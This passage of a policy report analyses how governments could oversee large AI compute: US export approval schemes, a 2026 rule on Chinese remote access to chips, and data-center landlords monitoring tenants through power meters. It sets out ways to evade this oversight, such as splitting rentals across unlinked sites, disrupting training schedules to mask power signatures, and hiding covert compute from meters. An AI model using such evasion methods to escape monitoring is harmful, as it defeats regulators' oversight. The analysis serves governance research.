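The older scheme for factories in China gives some evidence of how long approval lasts. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that the Bureau removed three companies from the scheme in December 2024. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, it removed three facilities in China at the end of 2025: Samsung's factory in Xi'an, SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi, and the factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel.

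In October 2023, the Commerce Department broadened Samsung's and SK Hynix's approvals so that they could keep importing American chipmaking tools. Less than two years later, it announced that it would withdraw those approvals, with 120 days' notice. It presented the decision as closing a loophole and did not accuse either company of breaking the terms.

The department said it would license equipment to keep the factories running but not to expand or upgrade them. It then gave both companies licences for 2026, so approval that had been open-ended now had to be renewed each year.

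This shows that the US government can use approved status to influence a foreign owner even after many years. But an owner might not want to rely on that status, because the government can withdraw it even if the owner has done nothing wrong, and a company planning a $30 billion campus would want more certainty. The Emirati deal gave G42 some of that certainty through an agreement between governments, though G42's approval also has an end date.

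Withdrawal would probably have less effect on a finished data center than on a chip factory. A factory needs a steady supply of spare parts and specialist servicing for its tools. AI chips also fail and need replacing, but a data center can lose some of them and keep running the rest for years.

Relaxing export policy could also free an approved data center from its conditions, because under the 2024 text, the conditions attached to a chip lapse once that chip no longer needs a licence for the country concerned. Officials could still examine records of earlier shipments, but the owner would no longer have to follow conditions such as limits on who could use the chips. A government that dropped a licence requirement to help exporters could therefore lose some oversight of chips it had already approved.

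### How approval compares with a cloud provider

The VEU scheme would have covered some of a cloud provider's four roles better than others.

| Role | Cloud provider | 2024 VEU scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its own site and customers' data | Four departments review the owner's security plan before chips arrive; officials can inspect later |
| Record keeper | Has continuous records of each customer's chips and hours | Owner reports its chips, customers and their use every six months |
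| Verifier | Can check customers' identities and look for signs of large training runs | Officials investigate the owner and can check its records, but don't watch its workloads |
| Enforcer | Can cut off a customer within minutes | Government can stop future shipments but can't switch off installed chips |

The VEU scheme looks strongest on security. An applicant with poor security might never receive the chips, whereas most cloud proposals would let the provider decide how to protect its machines, within whatever standards the law set. This difference matters most against state-backed hackers, the threat that providers' ordinary protections handle worst.

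The scheme is weakest on enforcement. A cloud company could disconnect a developer that had lost control of its model. The Commerce Department could revoke its approval of the data center where the model was running, but that would not stop the model. A threat to stop future chip shipments could still persuade the owner to shut the model down, provided the owner had control of it and wanted more chips.

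#### Foreign cloud companies

Approval and oversight through a provider could work well together when the approved data center rents out its chips. A foreign neocloud that wants to keep its VEU status has a reason to carry out the checks American officials require. The US regulator could not easily fine such a provider, but it could penalise it by withdrawing that status, which would bring more compute under provider-based oversight.

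If Megaspeed, the Singaporean company now on the US trade blacklist, had applied for VEU status in late 2024, it would have had to disclose its owners and its current and potential customers. That should have led officials to Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Megaspeed would also have had to describe its supply chain, which included Aivres, a server maker with ownership ties to a blacklisted Chinese company. Officials could have asked about these relationships before Megaspeed received many of its chips. Megaspeed might have lied, but it would have had to keep its answers consistent with its suppliers' records and its own half-yearly reports.

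Megaspeed had no need to apply in 2024, because approval is an alternative to ordinary licensing and American rules did not generally require a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia. Since November 2026, a company like Megaspeed has needed a licence in both countries. If the 2024 scheme survives, it would be more useful there now than when the Commerce Department created it.

#### Companies that use their own chips

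Approval is a poorer substitute for oversight through a cloud provider when the owner of the chips is also the user. Suppose a Saudi oil company bought 32,000 H100s to train its own models. As an approved end user, it would have to disclose its plans, protect the chips and let American inspectors visit. US officials would learn much more than they would from a simple sale. But if the company started a training run that broke the conditions, no cloud provider could cut off its access to the chips. An inspector might discover the run, and the United States could refuse to supply more chips, but the company could finish the run on the chips it had.

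The scheme also misses nearly all the largest known sites outside the hyperscalers. Of the 13 sites with at least 32,000 H100-equivalents, eight are in the United States, where the owner doesn't need an export licence. The Chinese site could not qualify. Exports to the sites in Norway, Australia and Portugal did not need a licence under the October 2024 rules. That leaves only Stargate UAE, with 250,000 of the 3 million H100-equivalents at these sites, or about 8%. The Diffusion Rule's wider licence requirement would have added the Portuguese site, which has about 1% of the total.

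The biggest gap is therefore in the United States. Even if officials had fully enforced every version of the VEU scheme, they could not have used its conditions to oversee SpaceXAI's work at Colossus 2. Congress could create a similar approval system for large American clusters, but that would require a new law on owning or operating compute, and the politics would differ from those of export control.

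#### Keeping leverage after delivery

A government could strengthen an approval scheme for foreign owners by releasing chips in batches and inspecting the site between batches. If the oil company wanted 32,000 chips, officials might release 8,000 at a time, so the company would have to pass three inspections before it could build the full cluster. The government would still lose much of its leverage after the last delivery, unless the owner planned to expand again.

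For the largest sites, an approval letter could also require the owner to hire a separate company to operate the machines, which would create an outside provider. The operator would need a contractual right to refuse the owner's jobs, and a regulator would need a way to punish it for failing to use that right. Some owners would refuse this arrangement, especially those that had bought chips to keep their work private, but the government could require anyone buying at that scale to accept it.

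## Export rules that reach remote use of chips

Until 19 November 2026, American export rules generally let a company in Malaysia buy American AI chips and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them itself. Since then, section 744.24 of the export regulations has required a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The US lists these countries, which include China, in Country Group D:5. Cloud companies abroad, large or small, now have a legal reason to find out where their customers are based.

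### How renting stayed legal when buying was not

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave a country, such as a machine or a copy of a program. Somebody in Beijing who uses a server in Malaysia receives only the results. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed its 2009 position on cloud computing in 2014 and treated software similarly, allowing foreigners to use a program on an American server without a licence if they could not download it.

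The rules on buying chips became much stricter. Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside China. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed in guidance that this applies to foreign subsidiaries, so a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for chips delivered in Malaysia. However, that subsidiary could still rent identical chips from another company in Malaysia.

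In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed the rules for some chips going to China itself. It used to refuse licences for them by default, and now reviews applications case by case when the seller and buyer meet certain conditions. The rule, published in the Federal Register, covers chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, qualifies and has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify.

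The January conditions also cap sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States, require independent testing, and require the Chinese buyer to keep out unauthorised remote users. So for most of 2026, a Chinese company buying H200s under licence had to check who was using them remotely, while a Malaysian company renting out stronger chips did not have to check its users.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to listed technology much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but it doesn't appear to have become law. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Bureau issued its November rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

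### What needs a licence

Under the November rule, the Bureau regulates the supply of the chips, and where the customer is headquartered determines whether that supply needs a licence. The Bureau still doesn't regulate the rental itself as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as one.

The rule covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. Chips that an American company installs in Virginia are not involved in any of these, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them without a licence under section 744.24. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals too.

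The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so an American chip stays covered even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

#### The threshold

The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips that serve the restricted customers:

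*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 H100s*

That is 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. Reaching the threshold would take fewer of the newer chips. It would take at most about 300 of Nvidia's B300s, or a little over four of its 72-chip racks.

A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small for frontier training. At 40% utilisation it would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and the cluster's 95 servers can run many copies of a trained model.

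Operators can easily apply the measure, even to bare-metal rentals, because it depends only on the number and type of chips. Its disadvantage is that it does not account for how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend appears to exceed it, although the first uses more than 100 times as many chip-hours.

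The Bureau's introduction to the rule leaves some doubt about whether to count several customers together. It refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" in the restricted countries, and in another to "an entity" there. If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 500 H100s, their total exceeds the threshold, though neither does alone. A cautious operator would count them together.

#### Linked data centers

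An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one service over several buildings, because the compute in "linked data centers" counts together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

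Unlinked sites count separately, which leaves some room for evasion. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s at each of 43 unconnected data centers and have as many chips as a frontier-capable cluster at the 10^26 threshold. It could use them to run finished models or do much of the work of reinforcement learning, but it couldn't easily train a model from scratch, because that needs fast links between the chips.

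#### Knowledge

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of supply. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. A server maker that receives an order from a small Singaporean company with a Chinese financier would therefore take a legal risk if it did not ask who the tenant is.

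According to the Bureau, data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese investor's minority stake would not be enough to trigger it. A company that really moved its head office and its parent to Singapore might also fall outside the requirement, although its owners' nationality should at least prompt more questions.

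#### Later changes and existing customers

The duty continues after delivery. An operator that has been serving Korean customers needs a licence when it switches 1,000 chips to a Chinese customer, even though no hardware moves.

Data centers that already served such customers before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. A separate provision lets qualifying shipments already on their way arrive by 21 December. The Bureau decides licence applications case by case, so it might allow some of these services to continue. For the best chips, this standard is milder than the one for sales, because the Bureau still presumes it will refuse licences to sell Blackwell chips to China.

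The rule also contains statements about whether earlier data-center deals serving Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". A company accused over an earlier deal would presumably cite the Bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defence.

#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user. The Bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception matters commercially because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run these systems on a very large scale.

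It is also the hardest part of the rule to police, because the same chips can run video recommendations in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. An operator can use documents to confirm where a company is headquartered, but it has only indirect signs, such as power use and network traffic, of what a tenant is running. A contract could restrict the tenant to recommendation work and give the operator the right to audit the tenant.

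### Five countries that now need licences for all advanced chips

A second part of the rule applies regardless of who the tenant is. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

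Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the exempt companies, but Morrison Foerster places the reporting duty on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

The exemption favours American cloud companies, including small ones. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda can build in Malaysia without this licence. The Dutch company Nebius, the British company Nscale and any local competitor need it for the same chips there. If the exemption lasts, it should shift some of Southeast Asia's compute to companies that American regulators can penalise directly.

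Section 744.24 still applies to American companies. If Microsoft let a Chinese developer use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, that use would need a licence, just as it would if a local company supplied them.

### A Malaysian neocloud with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud received 5,000 H100s in 2025, when it needed no American licence, and now agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the threshold. The other 4,000 don't count toward it because they serve customers from elsewhere.

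If the contract starts in January 2027, the neocloud has to obtain a licence first. If the tenant arrived in mid-2026, then by 17 February the neocloud must have a licence, end the contract, or take back about 250 chips to stay just below the threshold. If it wants 1,000 new chips for the tenant instead, it will need approval both because of where the tenant is headquartered and because the chips are being delivered to Malaysia. Its supplier will have to ask about both.

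Small changes to the facts change the answer under section 744.24:

| Change to the example | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant is a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Its ultimate parent is in China |
| The tenant is a Japanese company that resells all 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer | Yes, if the neocloud knows or has good reason to suspect it | The rule covers indirect access |
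| The tenant rents 700 chips | No | 11.1 million TPP |
| The tenant rents 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand | Only if the two sites are linked | 7.9 million TPP at each site |
| The tenant uses the chips only to recommend products | No | Recommender exception |
| A German company rents all 5,000 to train a new model | No | Its headquarters is in Germany |
| The neocloud is American | Yes | The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement |

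The German company would use five times as many chips as the Chinese one, but the rule doesn't require the neocloud to ask what the German company is training.

### A customer check with one main question

Section 744.24 does part of what researchers wanted from a know-your-customer scheme. It is binding and applies to foreign neoclouds that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have missed, but it covers much less of what a customer does.

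| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | American cloud companies, with allies adopting similar rules | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Anyone supplying covered chips outside the US |
| Customers | All above a high threshold | All foreign customers | Companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
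| Threshold | Total operations, revised periodically | None for identity checks | About 760 H100s |
| Main question | Who is the customer, and is it high-risk? | Who is the customer, and is it training a large model? | Where is the customer's ultimate parent based? |
| Status | Researchers' proposal | Never finished | Binding |

Most operators should be able to find out where a customer is headquartered. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost nearly $17 million a year, so a customer of that size normally negotiates a contract and has to show that it can pay, and asking who owns it adds little work. Checking is harder when the customer is a reseller or has complicated ownership, as in the chain that ran from Megaspeed through a Singaporean customer to Alibaba.

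Outsiders will struggle to check the operators' answers. A block of 760 H100s draws about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of the capacity at which Epoch AI usually starts to track an American site. Satellite images won't reveal it, and wouldn't show who was renting it if they did. American officials will depend on customer records, suppliers and informants.

The rule has little direct effect on the frontier-capable clusters outside the hyperscalers. Eight of the 13 known sites are in the United States and one belongs to Alibaba in China. The other four, in the UAE, Norway, Australia and Portugal, hold about 13% of the compute at the 13 sites, and none has a listed Chinese user. Their operators have to make sure they don't take on Chinese users, but they don't have to report what OpenAI or Microsoft does there. A company that uses its own chips for its own models has no customer to check,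 so the rule matters to it only if the company itself is Chinese.

#### Supply as the penalty

The US government can prosecute a company that breaks export law, but it can't easily collect a fine from a Malaysian neocloud with no American assets. Threatening to cut off future chips is more practical, and can change how companies behave before any official has decided a case. AIAIAI.FYI relays a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Nvidia asked its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that banks have paused lending for related projects. The threat is weaker against a neocloud that already has all the chips it wants.

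The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their status in the export-control system. These threats could matter in Singapore, which doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). If Singapore required customer checks under its own law, local regulators could inspect the operators and fine them, which American officials can't do from abroad.

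### Objections to the rule

The Bureau put the rule into force before inviting comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links his resignation to increased concern about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may find it harder to explain the unclear parts of a rule it didn't draft, and companies need to know how to add up tenants and when two data centers are linked.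 Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

The Bureau defends the rule's substance by arguing that it brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. This is reasonable, because a ban on selling a chip to a Chinese company achieves much less if the company can use the same chip over the Internet. But that argument doesn't justify putting the rule into effect before anyone could comment, although a long notice period would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips.

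Cost is another complaint. Wang (2026) warned in August, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that such controls could increase compliance work for cloud companies and data-center operators in Southeast Asia. The high threshold and the recommender exception partly address this concern. A small operator with no customer above 760 H100s has little to investigate, unless several of its customers are Chinese.

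The rule will probably cost more in lost business than in paperwork. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would rent about 190,000 H100s for three years at $2.50 an hour each. The government intended some of this loss, because the rule is supposed to stop Chinese companies from renting these chips. The figure also combines cancelled projects with those waiting for a licence. But a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers may also have to wait for its servers, and the Bureau could shorten that wait by deciding straightforward applications quickly.

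Egan and Heim warned that a ban on Chinese customers in American clouds would lead those customers to build up capacity at home or rent elsewhere. Their warning applies to this rule too. SemiAnalysis now expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run the finished ones abroad. That division would work well under the new rule, since a company can run finished models across many sites below the threshold, while training from scratch needs a large cluster.

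Training in China would probably be slower or more expensive, because the best American chips are scarce there. SemiAnalysis estimates, however, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Depending on the mix of chip models, that would be about 1 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly in the top half of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips or above it.

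American regulators would also lose some information from the move, because the United States has some influence over a provider that rents chips to a Chinese developer in Malaysia, but there is no such provider when the developer trains on its own machines in China. Strictly refusing licences would therefore reduce Chinese companies' access to compute while moving some of what remains beyond American oversight. Under the case-by-case policy, the Bureau could compromise by licensing some rentals on condition that the operator reports how the tenant uses the chips.

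## Data-center landlords as partial enforcers

Many companies that own AI chips rent the buildings that house them. CoreWeave leases its Denton and Helios sites in Texas from Core Scientific and Galaxy, and Fluidstack leases space at Lake Mariner from TeraWulf. These three sites are projected to hold about 680,000 H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the compute at the 13 known large sites outside the hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about companies that both own and operate data centers, but sites like these divide those roles between a landlord and a tenant.

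CoreWeave and Fluidstack can already cut off their own customers, so a landlord adds a second check on those customers. A landlord matters more when a company trains its own models on its own chips in a rented building, because the landlord may be the only outside company that can stop the work.

### Four ways to rent a data center

Clark (2026), in *Data centres*, a briefing for British MPs, distinguishes enterprise data centers, which one organisation owns and runs for itself, from colocation, in which a third party runs the building and rents out space. Landlords offer several versions of this:

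- In **retail colocation**, a tenant rents a few cabinets or a locked cage, usually for one to three years. Dozens or hundreds of tenants may share the building.
- In a **wholesale** lease, a tenant takes one or more whole halls, typically a megawatt or more, for five to fifteen years. The landlord runs the power and cooling, and the tenant looks after everything inside the hall.
- A **powered shell** is a building with a grid connection and fibre-optic cables. The tenant installs its own cooling, backup power and racks.
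- In a **whole-site lease**, often for 15 years or more, the tenant runs the entire site and may buy its own electricity. The landlord can be an investment fund with no staff there.

A cluster of 32,000 H100s needs about 45 megawatts, so it would not fit in a retail cage. The table shows what landlords typically know, though contracts vary.

| | Retail colocation | Wholesale hall | Powered shell | Whole-site lease |
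|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's identity | Name and payment details | Name, finances, usually the parent company | Name, finances, usually the parent company | Name, finances, usually the parent company |
| Power drawn | By cabinet or cage | By hall | Total, if the landlord supplies it | Often only the size of the grid connection |
| Cooling load | Mixed with other tenants' | Yes | No | No |
| Deliveries | Logged at the loading dock | Logged at the loading dock | Rarely | No |
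| Staff entry | Logged | Logged | Sometimes, at the gate | No |
| Network links | Often installs the cables | Which carriers serve the hall | Which carriers reach the building | Little |

Landlords therefore tend to know least about how their largest tenants use their sites. They do know who those tenants are, because a landlord usually borrows against a big lease and its lenders want to know who will pay the rent. Epoch AI names no owner for the chips at some large sites. The companies behind two of these sites, QTS in Iowa and DayOne in Malaysia, are landlords and could tell a regulator who their tenants are. If a tenant is a neocloud, though, the landlord might not know who the neocloud's customers are.

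### A tenant drawing 20 megawatts

Suppose a tenant in a wholesale hall draws 20 megawatts. An H100 has a maximum rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need electricity too. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

*20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per H100 ≈ 14,000 H100s*

At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about three weeks to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, and nearly seven months to perform 10^26.

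The amount of compute that 20 megawatts can run depends heavily on the type of chip. It would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of CoreWeave's Dalton site, which uses B300s, but fewer than 4,000 at the estimated efficiency of Alibaba's Zhangbei site. The tenant might also have no AI chips.

A landlord can narrow down which chips a tenant has without looking at any software. It has to know how much power and cooling each rack needs, and one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack of ordinary servers. Delivery records may also show the chip model. A law could require tenants above a certain size to give the landlord a list of their chips, which the landlord could compare with the power bill.

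### Can power use reveal training?

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute almost in lockstep and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use is less regular when a finished model is answering many users, because requests arrive at random and take different amounts of time.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the building's power supply could detect this rhythm. The researchers simulated a data center whose main job was either training or running models, with smaller training jobs in the background. The rhythm drifts when chips slow down or heat up, so they used an algorithm that follows a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the algorithm detected it in at least 96% of cases from five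 minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every 15 or 30 minutes would be too slow, but a landlord could install a faster one on the tenant's power supply, outside the tenant's control.

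A tenant could try to hide the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight general approaches, and only a severe disruption of the normal training schedule worked well. At its most effective, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the algorithm still detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a very small language model, the disrupted training also needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, our 20-megawatt tenant would need almost twice as long to finish.

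These results come from simulated power traces, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center of this kind. Some legitimate work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm. If the tenant is allowed to fine-tune models, detecting a training rhythm doesn't show that the tenant has broken a rule.

Equipment or software that protects the electricity grid could also hide the signal. Large, sudden swings in demand can destabilise a grid, and *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some proposed data centers have been refused because of them. It describes a power supply that turned an 80% drop in a rack's power use into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps power use up during pauses in training. A tenant could install either for good reasons, perhaps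 at the landlord's request. If the tenant used the hardware, a meter between it and the chips would still record the swings, but if the hardware is inside the racks, the landlord would need access to the tenant's machines to install the meter.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But a landlord normally has no right to open a tenant's servers and attach probes.

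A cruder clue to whether chips are training models or running them is how close they come to their maximum power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training leaves about 3% of the maximum unused, compared with about 21% for running models. A landlord that knew the chips' power ratings could look for this difference, but a very busy chatbot service might also run close to maximum power.

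#### Estimating the amount of computation

Even if a landlord knows that its tenant is training a model, it can't work out the size of the run accurately from the electricity used. In simplified form:

*energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead*

The meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, and the chip's clock speed and voltage, all of which the tenant controls. A tenant could declare a job that uses a lot of energy per operation, run it more efficiently, and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

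Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, since it assumes everything favours the cheater at once. They also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%.

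If the 41% limit also applied to 14,000 H100s, the tenant could hide about 4.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the limit to about 6% by adding restrictions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work. A landlord couldn't rerun the work without the tenant's code, so it would have to leave that check to a regulator.

### What a landlord can do to a tenant

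A landlord has four main ways to act against a tenant:

| Action | When it takes effect | What it stops | What holds the landlord back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a lease | Before the chips arrive | Use of that building | Lost rent |
| Disconnect power | Within minutes | Everything the tenant runs there | Uptime guarantees and claims for damages |
| Deny entry | Immediately | Repairs and new deliveries | Tenant's right of access |
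| Evict | Usually after months | Use of that building | Notice periods, courts, lenders |

Refusing a lease could be quite effective where electricity is scarce. In Britain, Clark notes, permission to connect to the grid can take years, so a company that landlords turned away could not quickly build its own data center. It could still look for a less careful landlord, unless the same duty applied to all landlords.

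Disconnecting the power is the only fast way to stop a job that is already running. In a wholesale hall, the landlord controls the power supply and the backup generators. Under a powered-shell or whole-site lease, the tenant often controls both, and the landlord may have to ask the electricity company to disconnect the site. If the tenant is a neocloud, a power cut also stops the work of every other customer in the space. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume elsewhere after losing only the most recent work.

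Denying entry does little in the short term because the tenant's engineers can work remotely. Over several months, failed parts would accumulate and the cluster would slow down.

Contracts make landlords reluctant to use any of these powers. Many contracts promise that power will be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. At $180 per kilowatt a month, a landlord would collect about $120,000 a day in rent from a tenant using 20 megawatts. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that tenant's 14,000 H100s would be worth $840,000 a day. A landlord that wrongly cut the power could therefore cost the tenant seven times the daily rent for each day of the outage.

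Many leases allow a landlord to suspend service if the tenant breaks the law or if a government orders it. For other breaches, the tenant usually gets time to fix the problem, often around 30 days. The landlord's lenders may also have to approve ending a major lease. A government that wanted landlords to act quickly would need to give them a clear order and protect them from being sued for obeying it.

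### Liability for diverted chips

American export law already gives landlords a reason to worry about smuggled chips. A provision called General Prohibition Ten bars people from storing, using, financing or servicing controlled goods, among other activities, if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, export rules in connection with those goods. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

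The provision doesn't mention landlords, and a landlord could argue that supplying electricity is not "servicing" a chip. But a landlord that kept housing servers it knew were smuggled would be taking a considerable risk. As elsewhere in export law, ignoring obvious warning signs would not protect it.

The November 2026 export rule may widen this risk. A landlord that transfers no chips would not normally need a licence under it. But if a tenant supplied a large amount of compute to a Chinese company without a licence, the landlord could be liable if it knowingly helped the tenant continue.

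This liability covers only export violations. If a tenant bought its chips legally, a landlord in Virginia can house them without asking what the tenant trains on them. Many smuggled chips are in China, where landlords have little reason to fear American prosecutors.

### Laws that regulate the building

Britain is preparing to regulate data centers directly. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make them essential services, with duties to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered amendments on 24 November and that the House of Lords was due to take up the bill again on 7 December. Even after the bill becomes law, ministers will have to write detailed regulations. In *UK Cyber Security Bill*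 (2026), Baker McKenzie expects the full system to take effect by 2028.

The UK Government's *Data centres* sets the threshold at one megawatt of computing equipment (roughly 700 H100s), or ten megawatts (roughly 7,000 H100s) for a company that runs a data center only for itself. Both thresholds are low enough to include any cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, even one built with efficient B300s. The British rules would therefore cover clusters too small for Epoch AI to find reliably from satellite images.

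Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, would be able to demand information, enter buildings, interview staff and issue fines, including daily fines for continuing breaches. Ten operators control two-thirds of Britain's data-center capacity, so Ofcom would have few companies to watch. Some intelligence services and systems that handle highly classified government data would be exempt.

Ofcom would check whether data centers are secure and reliable. Operators would initially have to provide mainly names, addresses and contact details. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that this information would help regulators monitor the sector's cyber-resilience, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Operators would not have to list their tenants or say how many AI chips each one has. They would have to tell affected customers about serious incidents,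 so they would at least need to know how to contact those customers.

Ministers could add categories of information by regulation. If the law allows them to go beyond cybersecurity, they could ask for the name of every tenant above ten megawatts, the chips it has installed and its monthly power use. Ofcom would then have a list of nearly every place in Britain where somebody could train a frontier model.

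Some British politicians also want a power to shut data centers down. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour MP, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems in it, during an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. Either proposal would give a landlord the legal cover it needs to cut off a tenant. In August the government proposed a different power, which would target the maker of a chip rather than the person using it. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers could order data centers and other essential services to disable or remove equipment from any supplier the ministers considered a security risk.

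The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 350 H100s, to report their energy use every year. An annual total doesn't show who used the power or whether a tenant spent three months training a model. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive covers companies that sell data-center services but not those that run a data center only for themselves, so it leaves out owner-operators that the British bill would include.

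Singapore has gone further by licensing the buildings. About two-thirds of its 70 data centers will need licences under a bill that parliament passed in October, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The law concerns security, resilience and energy efficiency, but the government could also use licensing to make data centers record their large tenants, which would be of obvious use after the Megaspeed case.

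### Which jobs suit a landlord

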